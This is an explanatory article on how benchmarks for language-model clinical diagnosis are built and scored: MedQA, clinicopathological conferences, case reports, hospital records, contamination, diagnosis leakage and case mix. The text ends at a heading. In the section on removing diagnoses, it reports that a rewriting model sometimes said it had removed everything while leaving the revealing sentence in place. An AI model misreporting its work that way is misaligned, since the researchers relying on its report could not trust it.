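# Building benchmarks for clinical diagnosis with language models: choosing cases, separating diagnosis from medical knowledge, and keeping test cases out of training data

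## What a diagnostic benchmark consists of and what its score means

A diagnostic benchmark is a fixed set of patient cases with known diagnoses. Researchers give the cases to a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, and count how often its diagnosis matches the known one. They use this count to compare models with each other and with doctors.

Benchmark cases come mainly from licensing exams for doctors and teaching material in medical journals. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 519 studies of language models in health care. Of these, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing-exam questions, and 5% used data from the care of real patients.

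*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a collection of questions from medical board exams and mock tests in three languages. Most researchers use "MedQA" to mean the English part, which has 12,723 questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE).

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned MedQA questions and 140 dermatology cases into simulated consultations. The model starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and has to ask for the rest.

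The Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) is an online quiz that has run since October 2005. Each case has a medical image, a short question and five possible answers. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* reports that readers had submitted more than 85 million answers to 945 cases by December 2023, and that on the average case 49.4% of answers were correct.

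### The parts of an item

Jin and colleagues give this case as an example. A 27-year-old man goes to an urgent care clinic after three days of pain when urinating. He has never had this before, and he reports no blood in his urine and no pelvic pain. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but on a recent trip to Cancun he had unprotected sex with someone he met in a bar. He has type 1 diabetes, controlled with an insulin pump, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His temperature, pulse and blood pressure are unremarkable, and he has no sores, rash or tenderness over the kidneys. His urine contains white blood cells and an enzyme they release, both signs of inflammation, but a urine culture grows nothing.

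All of that is the vignette, the written description of one patient. The last sentence of the item is the query, which here asks for the most likely cause of the symptoms. Four options follow: *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium; systemic lupus erythematosus, an autoimmune disease; *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*; and *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium behind syphilis. Chlamydia is the answer key, meaning the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. The other three are distractors. (Strictly, the key names a bacterium and not a disease, but to name it is to name the infection.)

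A good distractor fits part of the case. Syphilis also spreads through unprotected sex, but it usually causes a sore, and this patient has none. Tuberculosis of the urinary tract can cause white cells in the urine with a negative routine culture, but symptoms that began only three days ago would be unusual. Little supports lupus except that the patient's mother has a different autoimmune disease. Chlamydia fits the exposure, the pain, the white cells and the negative culture, since it does not grow in a routine culture.

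### What the vignette has already done

A doctor who meets this man at the clinic has none of these facts at the start. The doctor has to gather findings by asking questions, examining him and ordering tests, then list the diseases that could explain them (the differential diagnosis). The doctor then weighs each disease against the findings and commits to one. In practice, the doctor usually moves back and forth between these steps, because a disease on the list prompts a new question and the answer changes the list.

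In the exam item, somebody has already done the first job. They thought to ask about travel, sent the urine for culture, and wrote up the results so that the model doesn't have to read slides or test strips. They also removed nearly every irrelevant detail except the diabetes and the mother's arthritis. Much of the second job is done too, because the right disease is certain to be among the four options, and the model only has to weigh them and pick one. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, name the ready-made options as a limit of their own MedQA study, and add that such questions assume the information is sufficient for an answer. In a real record it may not be, and "I need another test first" is often the right response.

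Li and colleagues measured how much the finished vignette contributes. They gave models the query and the options every time, but varied the patient information:

| Information about the patient | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 55.8% | 84.7% |
| Age, sex and main complaint only | 45.6% | 58.5% |
| None | 36.7% | 46.3% |

Llama-3-70B, the stronger of the two, lost 26 percentage points when given only what a patient says on arrival. It also lost most of its advantage over GPT-3.5, which suggests that it was better mainly at using findings that someone else had collected. More surprisingly, both models still did clearly better than blind guessing when given no patient information at all (bottom row).

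### Accuracy and the chance level

The usual score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. In the study by Freyer and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the option marked correct on 1,233 of 1,273 MedQA questions, an accuracy of 96.86%.

Accuracy depends on scoring decisions that the headline figure doesn't show, such as what to do when a model refuses, stops mid-answer or replies in a form that the scoring program cannot read. Freyer and colleagues allowed up to ten further attempts after such a failure and counted the question as wrong if they all failed. For GLM-5, the retries alone raised accuracy from 89.71% to 94.97%.

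Differences between research teams can be far larger. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 83.82% in that study and 89.87% in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), on the same 1,273 questions. On the public *MedQA* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, it scored 43.30%. Vals AI drew its own sample of 2,000 MedQA questions, but a different sample can hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points. Differences in prompts and in how answers were read are likelier causes. A MedQA score therefore depends on the testing procedure as well as the model, and scores from different teams are only roughly comparable.

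The number of questions also limits how precise a score is. The 95% confidence interval around GPT-6.1 Sol's score, the range of true accuracies compatible with the result, runs from 95.75% to 97.68%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got one fewer question right, which doesn't show which model is more accurate. Small tests give much wider intervals. In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4V Turbo, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, scored 89% on 35 Image Challenge cases, with an interval from 73% to 97%.

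Accuracy also needs a floor to measure from. Someone who picks at random among *k* options is right 1/*k* of the time, so the chance level is 25% with four options and 20% with five. Jin and colleagues raised that floor themselves when they deleted one wrong option from each American question, a step they took to stay within fair use of the exam material. Suppose a model can work out a share *p* of the questions and guesses blindly on the others. Its accuracy *A* is then

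*A* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, which gives *p* = (*A* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*).

Yang and colleagues apply the same correction to a related measure, so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect score. By this formula, an accuracy of 36.7% with four options means a model can work out about 16% of the questions. The Image Challenge readers' 49.4%, with five options, corresponds to about 37%, and the same readers would be expected to score roughly 53% if each case had only four. The correction still gives too much credit, because a test-taker who rules out two distractors and guesses among the remaining options will beat blind guessing without having reached a diagnosis.

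### Splits, pretraining and the training cutoff

Jin and colleagues randomly divided the English questions into a training set of 10,178, a development set of 1,272 and a test set of 1,273. This division reflects how developers built such systems in 2020. They adjusted a model on the training questions, compared versions of it on the development questions, and ran the chosen version on the test questions to see how it did on questions that hadn't been used to adjust it.

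Their best system, BioBERT-Large, was trained in two stages. The first was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large body of text. For BioBERT, this text included research abstracts and papers from the PubMed database. The second was fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of the task itself, here the MedQA training questions. A search program also found passages in 18 medical textbooks and placed them before each question.

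Researchers now mostly skip fine-tuning and give a general-purpose model each question with a line of instructions. The split between training and test questions no longer offers the protection it once did, because it keeps test questions out of fine-tuning but not out of pretraining. Developers collect pretraining text from across the internet, where the MedQA test questions and their answer keys have been available since 2020.

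A model could have seen a test case in training only if the case appeared before the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing was added to its training data. Buckley and colleagues used GPT-4V Turbo's cutoff of April 2023 to sort their 945 Image Challenge cases. They found that 35 appeared after the cutoff and the other 910 could have been in the training data. MedQA's questions all date from 2020 or before, so the entire test split could have been in the training data of any recent model.

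### From 36.7% to 96.9%

| Date | Model | MedQA accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BioBERT-Large | 36.7% | Jin and colleagues |
| 2022 | Codex | 60.2% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9% | Freyer and colleagues |

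The first figure was poor even by the standards of its day. Jin and colleagues also tried a method with no trained model, which ran the question plus each option through a search engine over the textbooks and chose the option with the best match. It scored 36.1%. Two years later Codex, OpenAI's model for computer code, reached the human pass mark of about 60% when given five worked examples and using step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 and Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 then came within a point of the 87% that Nananukul and Kejriwal give as the expert level. That human level is less certain than it looks. Jin and colleagues declined to publish one, saying that examinees vary too much, with the best students getting nearly everything right and the weakest failing.

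Since then the test has stopped separating strong models. Vals AI retired MedQA from its rankings as saturated in April 2026. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, still led the list at 96.52%, although newer models had been coming out for more than a year. The rise from 94.7% in September 2026 to 96.9% in October doesn't show a month's progress either, because the two teams tested different models under different procedures. Even Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, scored 91.9% in the September evaluation, higher than both leading models of 2023.

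A correct letter doesn't show how the model arrived at it, so the problem that Jin and colleagues put in their title may only appear close to solved. Nananukul and Kejriwal distinguish between a model that reasons through the case, one that recognises the answer among the choices, and one that remembers the question from training. All three earn the same mark, though only the first works at all like a doctor.

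So the score doesn't show whether the items test diagnosis or whether the models had seen them before. Of 100 American questions that Jin and colleagues sampled, 98 described a patient, but a MedQA question may be about the best treatment, the next test or the mechanism of a condition instead of the diagnosis, and accuracy counts all of these together. Vals AI warns that the public questions may have been in the pretraining data, and Freyer and colleagues, who report the highest score in the table, did not measure prior exposure.

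## Choosing the source of the cases

Most research teams take the cases for a diagnostic benchmark from exam question banks, teaching conferences, journal case reports or hospital records rather than writing their own. Other people chose those cases to examine students, teach colleagues or document care. Their choices determine which diseases the benchmark contains, how clearly the vignettes point to them, and how far researchers can trust the answer key.

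### Exam question banks

The American part of MedQA comes from MedBullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three websites that prepare students for the USMLE. Jin and colleagues scraped both real and mock exam questions that were free to read on these sites. Two of the three web addresses they list lead to material for Step 1, the part of the exam that covers basic medical science. This may be one reason why many MedQA items ask for something other than a diagnosis.

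They then changed the questions fairly little, removing duplicates, shuffling the options and deleting one wrong option at random from each question. Finally, they split the questions randomly into training (80%), development (10%) and test (10%) sets.

Shuffling guards against the habits of question writers, who may favour certain positions for the right answer. In the development set the right answer is most often B, but only 27.1% of the time, so a model that always answers B gains about two points over chance. A weakness of the random split is that it put questions from the same website, and probably from the same writers, in both the training and test sets. The test set therefore measures how well a system handles more of the same material. A split by website would have shown whether the system could handle questions from a source it hadn't trained on.

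Jin and colleagues also checked whether their 18 textbooks held enough information to answer the questions. Two doctors looked for the evidence behind 100 development questions and found enough for 88. A system that answered those 88 correctly from the books and guessed among four options on the other 12 would get about 91 right. Current models score higher than that, presumably because they were trained on far more than 18 books. The check did not test whether the answer keys were correct.

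For most exam questions, the writer starts from a disease and invents a patient who has it, so nobody had to work out the diagnosis. The answer key is correct by design, unless the writer made a mistake or medical opinion has changed since.

One of the MedQA items that Jin and colleagues reprint shows how question writers work. It asks for a test instead of a diagnosis, but the technique is the same. A 67-year-old man who has moved from another state sees a new doctor. He feels well, but he has had a mild cough with clear sputum for a year and has urinated more often for two years. He had a normal colonoscopy four years ago, and he has smoked a pack of cigarettes a day since he was 20. The correct answer is an ultrasound of the abdomen, which doctors use to check older men who have smoked for a bulge in the main artery. Each wrong option matches another detail of the case: a sputum culture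 for the cough, a bladder ultrasound and a prostate blood test for the urination, and a colonoscopy for his age, though the earlier normal result makes that unnecessary.

Almost every detail in that vignette is deliberate. A test-taker can assume that each one either points to the answer or makes a wrong option tempting, and that exactly one option is best. A doctor can't make either assumption about a real patient. In a real clinic, the same man might leave with two or three tests booked, and much of what he said would turn out to be irrelevant.

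Writing cases this way probably raises scores. Jin and colleagues found that the questions on which their textbook search did well tended to contain terms specific to one condition. In one, a stressed young woman has nausea and headaches that switch from side to side and get worse with loud sounds or bright light. A search for those words leads to migraine. When the symptoms fit many diseases, the search returned passages about a range of conditions and missed the right one. Exam writers have good reason to use the textbook form of a disease, since students have to know it. But a model that does well on such cases may do worse with patients who have only half of the typical features.

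### Clinicopathological conferences

At a clinicopathological conference (CPC), an expert receives a real patient's history and early test results, reasons towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues, and then learns the true one. Richard Cabot introduced the best-known series, held at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* prints lightly edited transcripts. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, counted 7,102 such cases between October 1923 and February 2025.

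The main strength of these cases is their reliable answer key. The diagnosis usually rests on pathology, the laboratory examination of tissue or other samples, which is about as certain as a diagnosis gets.

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google made one of the larger early benchmarks from the series, described in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023). They licensed the texts from the journal and considered 326 cases from the ten years to August 2023. They excluded 23 that were mainly about management rather than diagnosis, which leaves 303, although the study reports results on 302. Just over half of the cases, 159, came from internal medicine, followed by neurology with 42 and paediatrics with 33. The history alone averages 1,044 words, compared with about 117 words and punctuation marks for a whole MedQA question.

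Twenty qualified internists also took the test, with up to ten guesses per case. Working without books or the internet, they listed the right diagnosis for 33.6% of cases. Google's model listed it for 59.1% and put it first for 29%. The internists had a median of nine years' experience, so their low score reflects the difficulty of the cases more than a lack of skill. McDuff and colleagues describe the cases as "diagnostic puzzles". Routine cases, such as pneumonia that clears up with standard antibiotics, give an expert little to discuss in front of an audience.

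Buckley, Conci and colleagues acknowledge this bias as a limitation of their work, describing the CPCs as highly curated, with too many rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones. The bias could also give a model a shortcut. If it has learned that the obvious diagnosis is often wrong in this series, it can rate that diagnosis as less likely before weighing any evidence about the patient.

A CPC write-up also gives the model some of the doctor's diagnostic reasoning, because it records normal findings that a doctor had to think of looking for, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. When Buckley, Conci and colleagues deleted these findings, models put the right diagnosis first in about 2 to 3% fewer cases. This small effect suggests that the models relied mainly on the abnormal findings.

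Their benchmark, CPC-Bench, has 47,648 questions in ten tasks. Only some require a diagnosis; others require the model to plan further tests, identify the paper that supports a medical claim, or read an image. The NEJM Image Challenge is one of the ten tasks. For the main diagnostic tasks, the team took the 409 CPCs from January 2015 to February 2025 and kept the 377 that have a section headed "Differential Diagnosis". The model reads the case presentation and ranks ten possible diagnoses.

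On a benchmark like this, the score on the diagnostic task alone measures diagnostic ability better than a pooled score does. CaBot, the team's system, answered 81% of the text questions correctly, but that figure combines the 377 ranked lists with other items, including 1,869 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the case texts.

"Accuracy on the CPCs" also measures different things in different studies. McDuff and colleagues selected cases by topic, while CPC-Bench uses cases selected by heading, and the periods they cover only partly overlap. SDBench, which requires the model to order tests itself, uses another 304 cases from the same journal. Copyright makes it harder to agree on a common set. Buckley, Conci and colleagues keep the 377 cases on a private leaderboard and plan to release only 100, with the journal's permission.

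### Journal case reports and mixed collections

Doctors also publish case reports on individual patients, usually because something about the case was unusual. These reports far outnumber CPCs, and many have licences that allow reuse. The answer key is the treating team's diagnosis, and how firmly the team established it varies between reports.

Models score much lower on some of these reports than on exam questions. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, compare published scores on MedQA and on DiagnosisArena, a set of case reports from leading journals. OpenAI's o3 model gets 93.3% on MedQA and 51.1% on DiagnosisArena. For two closely related versions of Meta's Llama 70B, the figures are 78.4% and 18.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models chose from a list of options on MedQA but had to name the disease without one on DiagnosisArena.

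MeDxBench removes that difference. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, built it from five public collections, and every case asks for a diagnosis in free text. They gave the complete cases to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Collection | Kind of case | Cases kept | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | Vignettes from websites and experts | 200 of 200 | 65.5% |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 847 of about 194,000 | 76.3% |
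| MedQA | USMLE-style questions | 1,489 of about 12,000 | 68.6% |
| DiagnosisArena | Journal case reports | 897 of 915 | 31.7% |
| PubMed | Case reports chosen by doctors | 988 of 988 | 92.0% |

With the same model and answer format, scores on MedQA and DiagnosisArena still differ by 37 points, so the source of the cases matters a good deal. The label "case report" is a poor guide to how hard a case will be, since the last two rows are both collections of published case reports, yet their scores differ by 60 points. Sanghvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had seen the PubMed reports in training. The scoring may also have raised the PubMed result, because PubMed is the only one of the five collections in which a case can have several accepted diagnoses, and a match with any of them counts.

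The team applied the same rules to all five collections. They kept only cases with a known diagnosis and a description longer than 200 characters, and removed questions about treatment or general medical knowledge. They also removed duplicates across collections. This left 4,421 cases in 20 specialties.

The 200-character minimum is low, at about two sentences. The cases that passed range from 212 to 9,848 characters, so a correct answer can take very different amounts of work. The team also excluded cases that need a picture or video, but kept those with a written report of a scan. This lets text-only models use the benchmark, but it removes patients whose diagnosis depends on seeing something and gives the model a specialist's reading of every remaining scan.

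The average score on a benchmark that mixes sources depends heavily on which sources its builders include, and can also depend on how they weight them. Sanghvi and colleagues report an average of 66.8% for GPT-4o with complete cases. This is the plain mean of the five percentages in the table, so the 200 cases of CRAFT-MD count as much as the 1,489 from MedQA. Weighting every case equally would raise the average only to 67.7%, but leaving out DiagnosisArena would raise the plain mean to 75.6%.

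### Records of real patients

Hospital records are an alternative source of cases. They describe patients whom no editor picked for being interesting, and they have missing results, conflicting findings and complaints that never lead to a diagnosis. Diseases also appear in the records in roughly the same proportions as among the hospital's patients.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) used random selection to get this benefit, comparing language models and doctors on patients from the emergency room of a large Boston hospital. Both gave diagnoses on the patient's arrival, after a doctor's first evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors, it covered 76 emergency cases, and on arrival the model gave a correct or nearly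 correct diagnosis in 67.1% of them, against 50.0% to 55.3% for the doctors. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The patients were certainly more typical than those in a CPC, but with only 76 of them, the 95% confidence interval around the model's 67.1% runs from about 56% to 77%.

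Larger benchmarks rely on databases from which hospitals have already removed names and other identifying details. The main one is MIMIC-IV, which holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, used it to build EDBench-CP, which contains 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain. They chose visits by complaint, regardless of the final diagnosis, and the 94 most common diagnoses account for half of the visits. The best of the ten models they tested, Qwen3.8-27B, was right about half the time when it had to request the test results itself.

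Even here, the patients are a selected group. Wu and colleagues began with emergency visits that ended in a hospital admission and had a discharge note, which supplies the answer key. They then excluded transfers from other hospitals, injuries, patients with no heart tracing (ECG) from the emergency department, and visits whose recorded complaint was already a diagnosis. Requiring an admission also left out patients who went home from the emergency department, who would have included many of the mildest cases.

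The harder problem is the answer key. The most common final diagnosis in EDBench-CP is "chest pain", at 7.4%. It usually means that doctors ruled out the dangerous causes and never found a specific one. This makes it an awkward answer to score against, because a model that names a likely cause will be marked wrong even if it is right. Wu and colleagues also warn that some cases can't be solved from the record, and that a discharge diagnosis may rest on later information or be mistaken.

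In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often the answer key includes diagnoses that the available evidence doesn't support. They took 154,834 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV that ended in admission, cut off each record at the moment of admission, and used the diagnoses the hospital billed for the emergency visit as the key. A language model then checked each diagnosis against the shortened record. It judged 32.7% of the 242,729 diagnoses fully supported and 37.0% partly supported, for example by a drug the patient was already taking. It found no support for the other 30.4%, some of which depended on bacterial cultures that came back later or scans done at a different hospital. The main EarlyDx score counts only the fully supported diagnoses, which excludes about two-thirds of the labels. Four clinicians re-checked the sorting, and the ranking of systems stayed the same under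 their stricter standard.

Li, Guo and colleagues also removed diagnoses that only name a symptom, which Wu and colleagues had kept. This makes the answer key cleaner but excludes patients for whom the right conclusion is that no specific cause has been found, and emergency doctors see such patients every day. For a test of emergency diagnosis, keeping these cases seems better, provided the scoring accepts a cautious answer.

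Privacy is the other reason such benchmarks are rare. *MedGuideX* (2026) lists the terms for the datasets it uses. Anyone may copy MedQA under a permissive software licence. To use a set of hospital cases drawn from MIMIC, researchers must complete a course on research with human data, register as approved users and sign an agreement. For ER-Reason, another emergency dataset, the contributors also review each proposed study. Such rules help keep the cases out of training data, but they make it harder for outsiders to check the cases. They may also explain why so much of this work relies on a few institutions. EDBench-CP and EarlyDx describe patients from the same Boston hospital, which has its own ways of writing notes and assigning diagnoses.

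### Removing the diagnosis from the case text

Nearly all of these texts were written after the diagnosis was made, so they often contain it. Writers of exam items have already left it out of the case description. A CPC gives the answer in a later section, so McDuff and colleagues could cut the expert's discussion, the final diagnosis, and any scans or biopsies that came after the initial presentation. Case reports and hospital notes need closer editing because the diagnosis may appear anywhere. For MeDxBench, Sanghvi and colleagues blanked out explicit mentions of the diagnosis, then checked by hand that they had not also removed useful clinical evidence.

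A history can reveal the diagnosis without naming the disease, so searching for the name is not enough. Wu and colleagues quote a history that reads "started on heparin for possible NSTEMI given ST depressions and troponin 0.08". NSTEMI is a type of heart attack, and the blood thinner, abnormal heart tracing and raised blood marker would reveal it even if that word were removed. Wu and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each history as a doctor could have recorded it when the patient arrived. The rewriting removed a diagnosis from 4,754 histories, treatments from 7,393 and test results from 8,356.

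The model sometimes reported that it had removed everything when it had left the sentence that gave away the diagnosis in place, word for word. Wu and colleagues added a separate program that searched each rewritten history for test results, treatments and working diagnoses. When the program found any, the model had to try again, up to twice. The model could also remove too much. A doctor would know about a patient's earlier heart attack on arrival, so the model was instructed to keep findings from previous admissions.

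Another part of the study by Buckley, Conci and colleagues shows how much a leak can matter. They gave CaBot 72 letters in which doctors had referred patients with unexplained illnesses to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme. CaBot named the right category of disease for 69.4% of the patients. On 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis, it was right 38.5% of the time. Leakage may not account for the whole gap, since a doctor who already suspects the right disease probably has a patient with clearer signs of it. Still, the lower figure is the better estimate of how well CaBot can diagnose without being given the answer.

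EarlyDx shows the same pattern on a larger scale. About 43% of its fully supported diagnoses appear word for word in the material the model reads, for instance in a radiologist's report. Models without special training found 37% to 65% of these, but only 3% to 31% of the diagnoses they had to infer. Li, Guo and colleagues left such mentions in, because a doctor would have had the same reports, and scored the two groups separately. A benchmark builder who can't remove every mention can at least report separate scores too. If accuracy is much higher on the cases that contain the answer, the overall score partly measures how well the model finds answers in the text.

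### How the mix of diseases changes the score

The sources differ in who chose the cases, what the key rests on, and which patients they contain too many of:

| Source | Who chose the cases, and why | What the answer key rests on | Over-represented patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question banks | Question writers, to test students | The writer's intention | Textbook forms of diseases on the syllabus |
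| CPCs | Hospital doctors and journal editors, to teach | Usually pathology | Rare diseases and odd forms of common ones |
| Journal case reports | Treating doctors and editors, to record something unusual | The treating team's conclusion | Rare or surprising cases |
| Hospital records | Researchers, by general rules such as "chest pain, admitted" | Discharge or billing diagnosis | People ill enough to be admitted |

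The last column can change a score by itself. Suppose a model is right on 95% of common diseases and 60% of rare ones. If a share *r* of the cases are rare, its accuracy is

*A* = 0.95(1 − *r*) + 0.60*r*.

The same model scores 91.5% on a test with 10% rare cases and 67% on a test with 80% rare cases, although its accuracy on each kind of disease is the same in both.

The mix can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model is right on 90% of common diseases and 70% of rare ones. The first model scores higher when 10% of cases are rare (91.5% to 88%), but the second scores higher when 80% are rare (74% to 67%). They tie when a third of the cases are rare. A hospital that picked its model from a leaderboard of puzzle cases could therefore end up with the one that is worse for most of its patients.

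Published results show gaps this large, although the studies differ in more than their mix of cases. GPT-4o scored 31.7% on DiagnosisArena's journal cases. *Performance evaluation of large language models* reports 86.0% for the same model on 154 patients who came to a Chinese emergency department with common acute illnesses in early 2025. Junior emergency doctors scored 77.5% on those patients.

MeDxBench allows a cleaner comparison because the procedure is the same throughout. Of its 4,113 distinct diagnoses, 57% are rare, meaning that they affect fewer than 1 person in 2,000. A basic GPT-4o system that had to question a simulated patient scored 56.3% on common diseases and 37.1% on rare ones. The team's improved version, MeDxAgent, scored 61.1% and 49.0%, a gain of 4.8 points on common diseases and 11.9 on rare ones. The overall gain therefore depends on the mix of cases. In a test with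 only these two groups, it would be 5.5 points if 10% of cases were rare and 10.5 points if 80% were.

The mix of cases also affects which answer is best, and an average score will not show this. Suppose some findings are 20 times as likely in a rare disease as in a common one that resembles it. If a clinic sees 100 patients with the common disease for each one with the rare disease, a patient with these findings is still five times as likely to have the common disease. In a collection of puzzles with equal numbers of both, the rare disease is 20 times as likely. A model that does best on the puzzles will name the rare disease whenever it sees these findings, and in the clinic it will usually be wrong. Some of the errors in EDBench-CP are consistent with this. Over-diagnosis was among the leading causes of failure when models had the whole record, though Wu and colleagues did not test whether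 training on unusual cases caused it.

An uneven mix can be deliberate. Wu and colleagues chose 400 of the 9,302 visits for their main test, making sure to include enough dangerous conditions. Heart attacks, blood clots in the lung and other emergencies make up 16.2% of the full set but 35% of the 400. Aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, accounts for only 26 of the 9,302 visits, so a random sample of 400 would have included about one. The larger share of emergencies makes it possible to measure how often models miss them, but the average score no longer reflects accuracy across the original mix of patients. To recover that figure, researchers have to report accuracy for each disease group and weight it by the group's share among the patients of interest, which they can do only if the benchmark's builders recorded each case's group.

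## Separating diagnosis questions from other medical questions

To score diagnosis separately on MedQA, researchers have to pick out the questions that ask for a diagnosis. This takes judgment, and published filters for MedQA keep anywhere from 7% to more than 20% of the questions they sort.

### Three types of question

A diagnosis question gives a patient's findings and asks for the disease or condition that explains them. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reprints a typical one from MedQA. A 35-year-old woman has had double vision for a month, and struggles to climb stairs and brush her hair. Her symptoms get worse with exercise and go away after a few hours of rest. One eyelid droops, and it droops further when she looks up at the ceiling for two minutes. The question asks for the most likely diagnosis, which is myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system blocks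 signals from nerves to muscles.

A management or mechanism question also describes a patient, but it asks for a treatment, a test, a cause at the cellular level or an outcome. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a 45-year-old mechanic suddenly becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are narrow. The question asks for the best treatment. A doctor would first suspect pesticide poisoning, but the correct answer is a drug.

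A knowledge question asks for a medical fact and doesn't require diagnosing a patient. Thapa and colleagues give the example of a question about which element causes a form of poisoning in livestock. Some knowledge questions mention a patient but supply the diagnosis. Another of their examples describes a four-year-old boy with Klippel-Feil syndrome, in which bones of the neck are fused, and asks which shoulder movement is likely to be most limited. The test-taker only needs to know the syndrome's effects.

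Most of the questions that are hard to classify ask for a cause. The answer to "What is the most likely cause of this patient's symptoms?" can be a disease, an organism, or a missing enzyme, so the question has to be classified by its answer key. If the answer is heart failure, it is a diagnosis question, even though the word "diagnosis" never appears, but if the answer is a missing enzyme, it is a question about mechanism.

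Questions that ask for an organism are harder to classify. In the MedQA item about the man with pain on urinating, choosing *Chlamydia trachomatis* is effectively diagnosing the infection. Another item might describe an obvious pneumonia and ask which bacterium is responsible, so the test-taker has to supply only the more specific diagnosis. Counting both as diagnosis questions seems reasonable, since doctors choose antibiotics by organism, but a stricter benchmark builder could exclude the second.

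Other items require a diagnosis without asking for one. For example, a vignette might describe a man whose arm and leg have grown steadily weaker, with wasted muscles and unusually brisk reflexes, and ask which gene can cause his illness when mutated. The correct answer is *SOD1*. The model is expected to recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and then recall a gene linked to it. If it answers incorrectly, we can't tell which step failed. It could also choose *SOD1* without making the diagnosis, because that may be the only option connected with a nerve disease. Under the definition used here, this is a mechanism question.

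A builder could turn such an item into a diagnosis question by changing the question to "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and making ALS the correct answer. A doctor would then need to check the new answer. This method doesn't work for every vignette. For example, the 67-year-old smoker who should have an abdominal ultrasound has no established disease to name.

### What MedQA's own division measures

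Jin and colleagues divided MedQA's questions into two types. Type 1 asks for a single piece of medical knowledge. Type 2 describes a patient first and then asks something about the case. They sorted 100 questions from each part of the dataset by hand:

| Part of MedQA | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 98 |
| Mainland China | 75 | 25 |
| Taiwan | 69 | 31 |

The American part therefore contains almost no bare knowledge questions, which is one reason researchers use it to test clinical skill. But type 2 covers any question with a patient in it, so it would include the questions about the mechanic with the tractor and the man with ALS. The 98% is an upper limit on the share of diagnosis questions, and the true share is far lower.

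### Filtering by the wording of the query

The simplest filter searches the query for a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues applied one to the 10,178 questions in MedQA's training set. They found the queries that contain the word "diagnosis" and kept those with the two most common wordings. The longer one, "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?", appears in 588 questions, and the shorter "what is the most likely diagnosis?" appears in another 131. These 719 questions make up 7.1% of the training set.

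Anyone can repeat this with a few lines of code and get the same 719 questions. Nearly all of them should be true diagnosis questions, because the query is explicitly about diagnosis. The filter's weakness is that it rejects every item that asks for the most likely cause, the condition responsible or the disorder the patient has, including the chlamydia item. It may also reject some kinds of disease more than others. For example, if exam writers tend to test infections by asking for the organism, the benchmark will have too few infections.

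The same method finds even less in MedMCQA, a collection of about 194,000 Indian entrance-exam questions. Jia and colleagues found 642 single-answer questions in its training set that ask for the "most likely diagnosis", and dropped three whose options were pictures. The low yield is to be expected, since many MedMCQA questions are short and factual.

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) also filtered cases by the text of the query in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. They had trained a model to ask more informative questions and wanted to test it on MediQ's simulated consultations. Their fixed filter selected 129 cases that ask directly for a diagnosis, 10.1% of the 1,272 MediQ cases that come from MedQA.

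Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 7.1% and 10.1%. MedQA's split is random, so each wording should be about equally common in every part. The two phrases Jia and colleagues used should match about 90 of 1,272 questions, and almost always between 72 and 108. A filter that selects 129 (10.1%) probably accepts more wordings than those two phrases.

### Filtering with a language model

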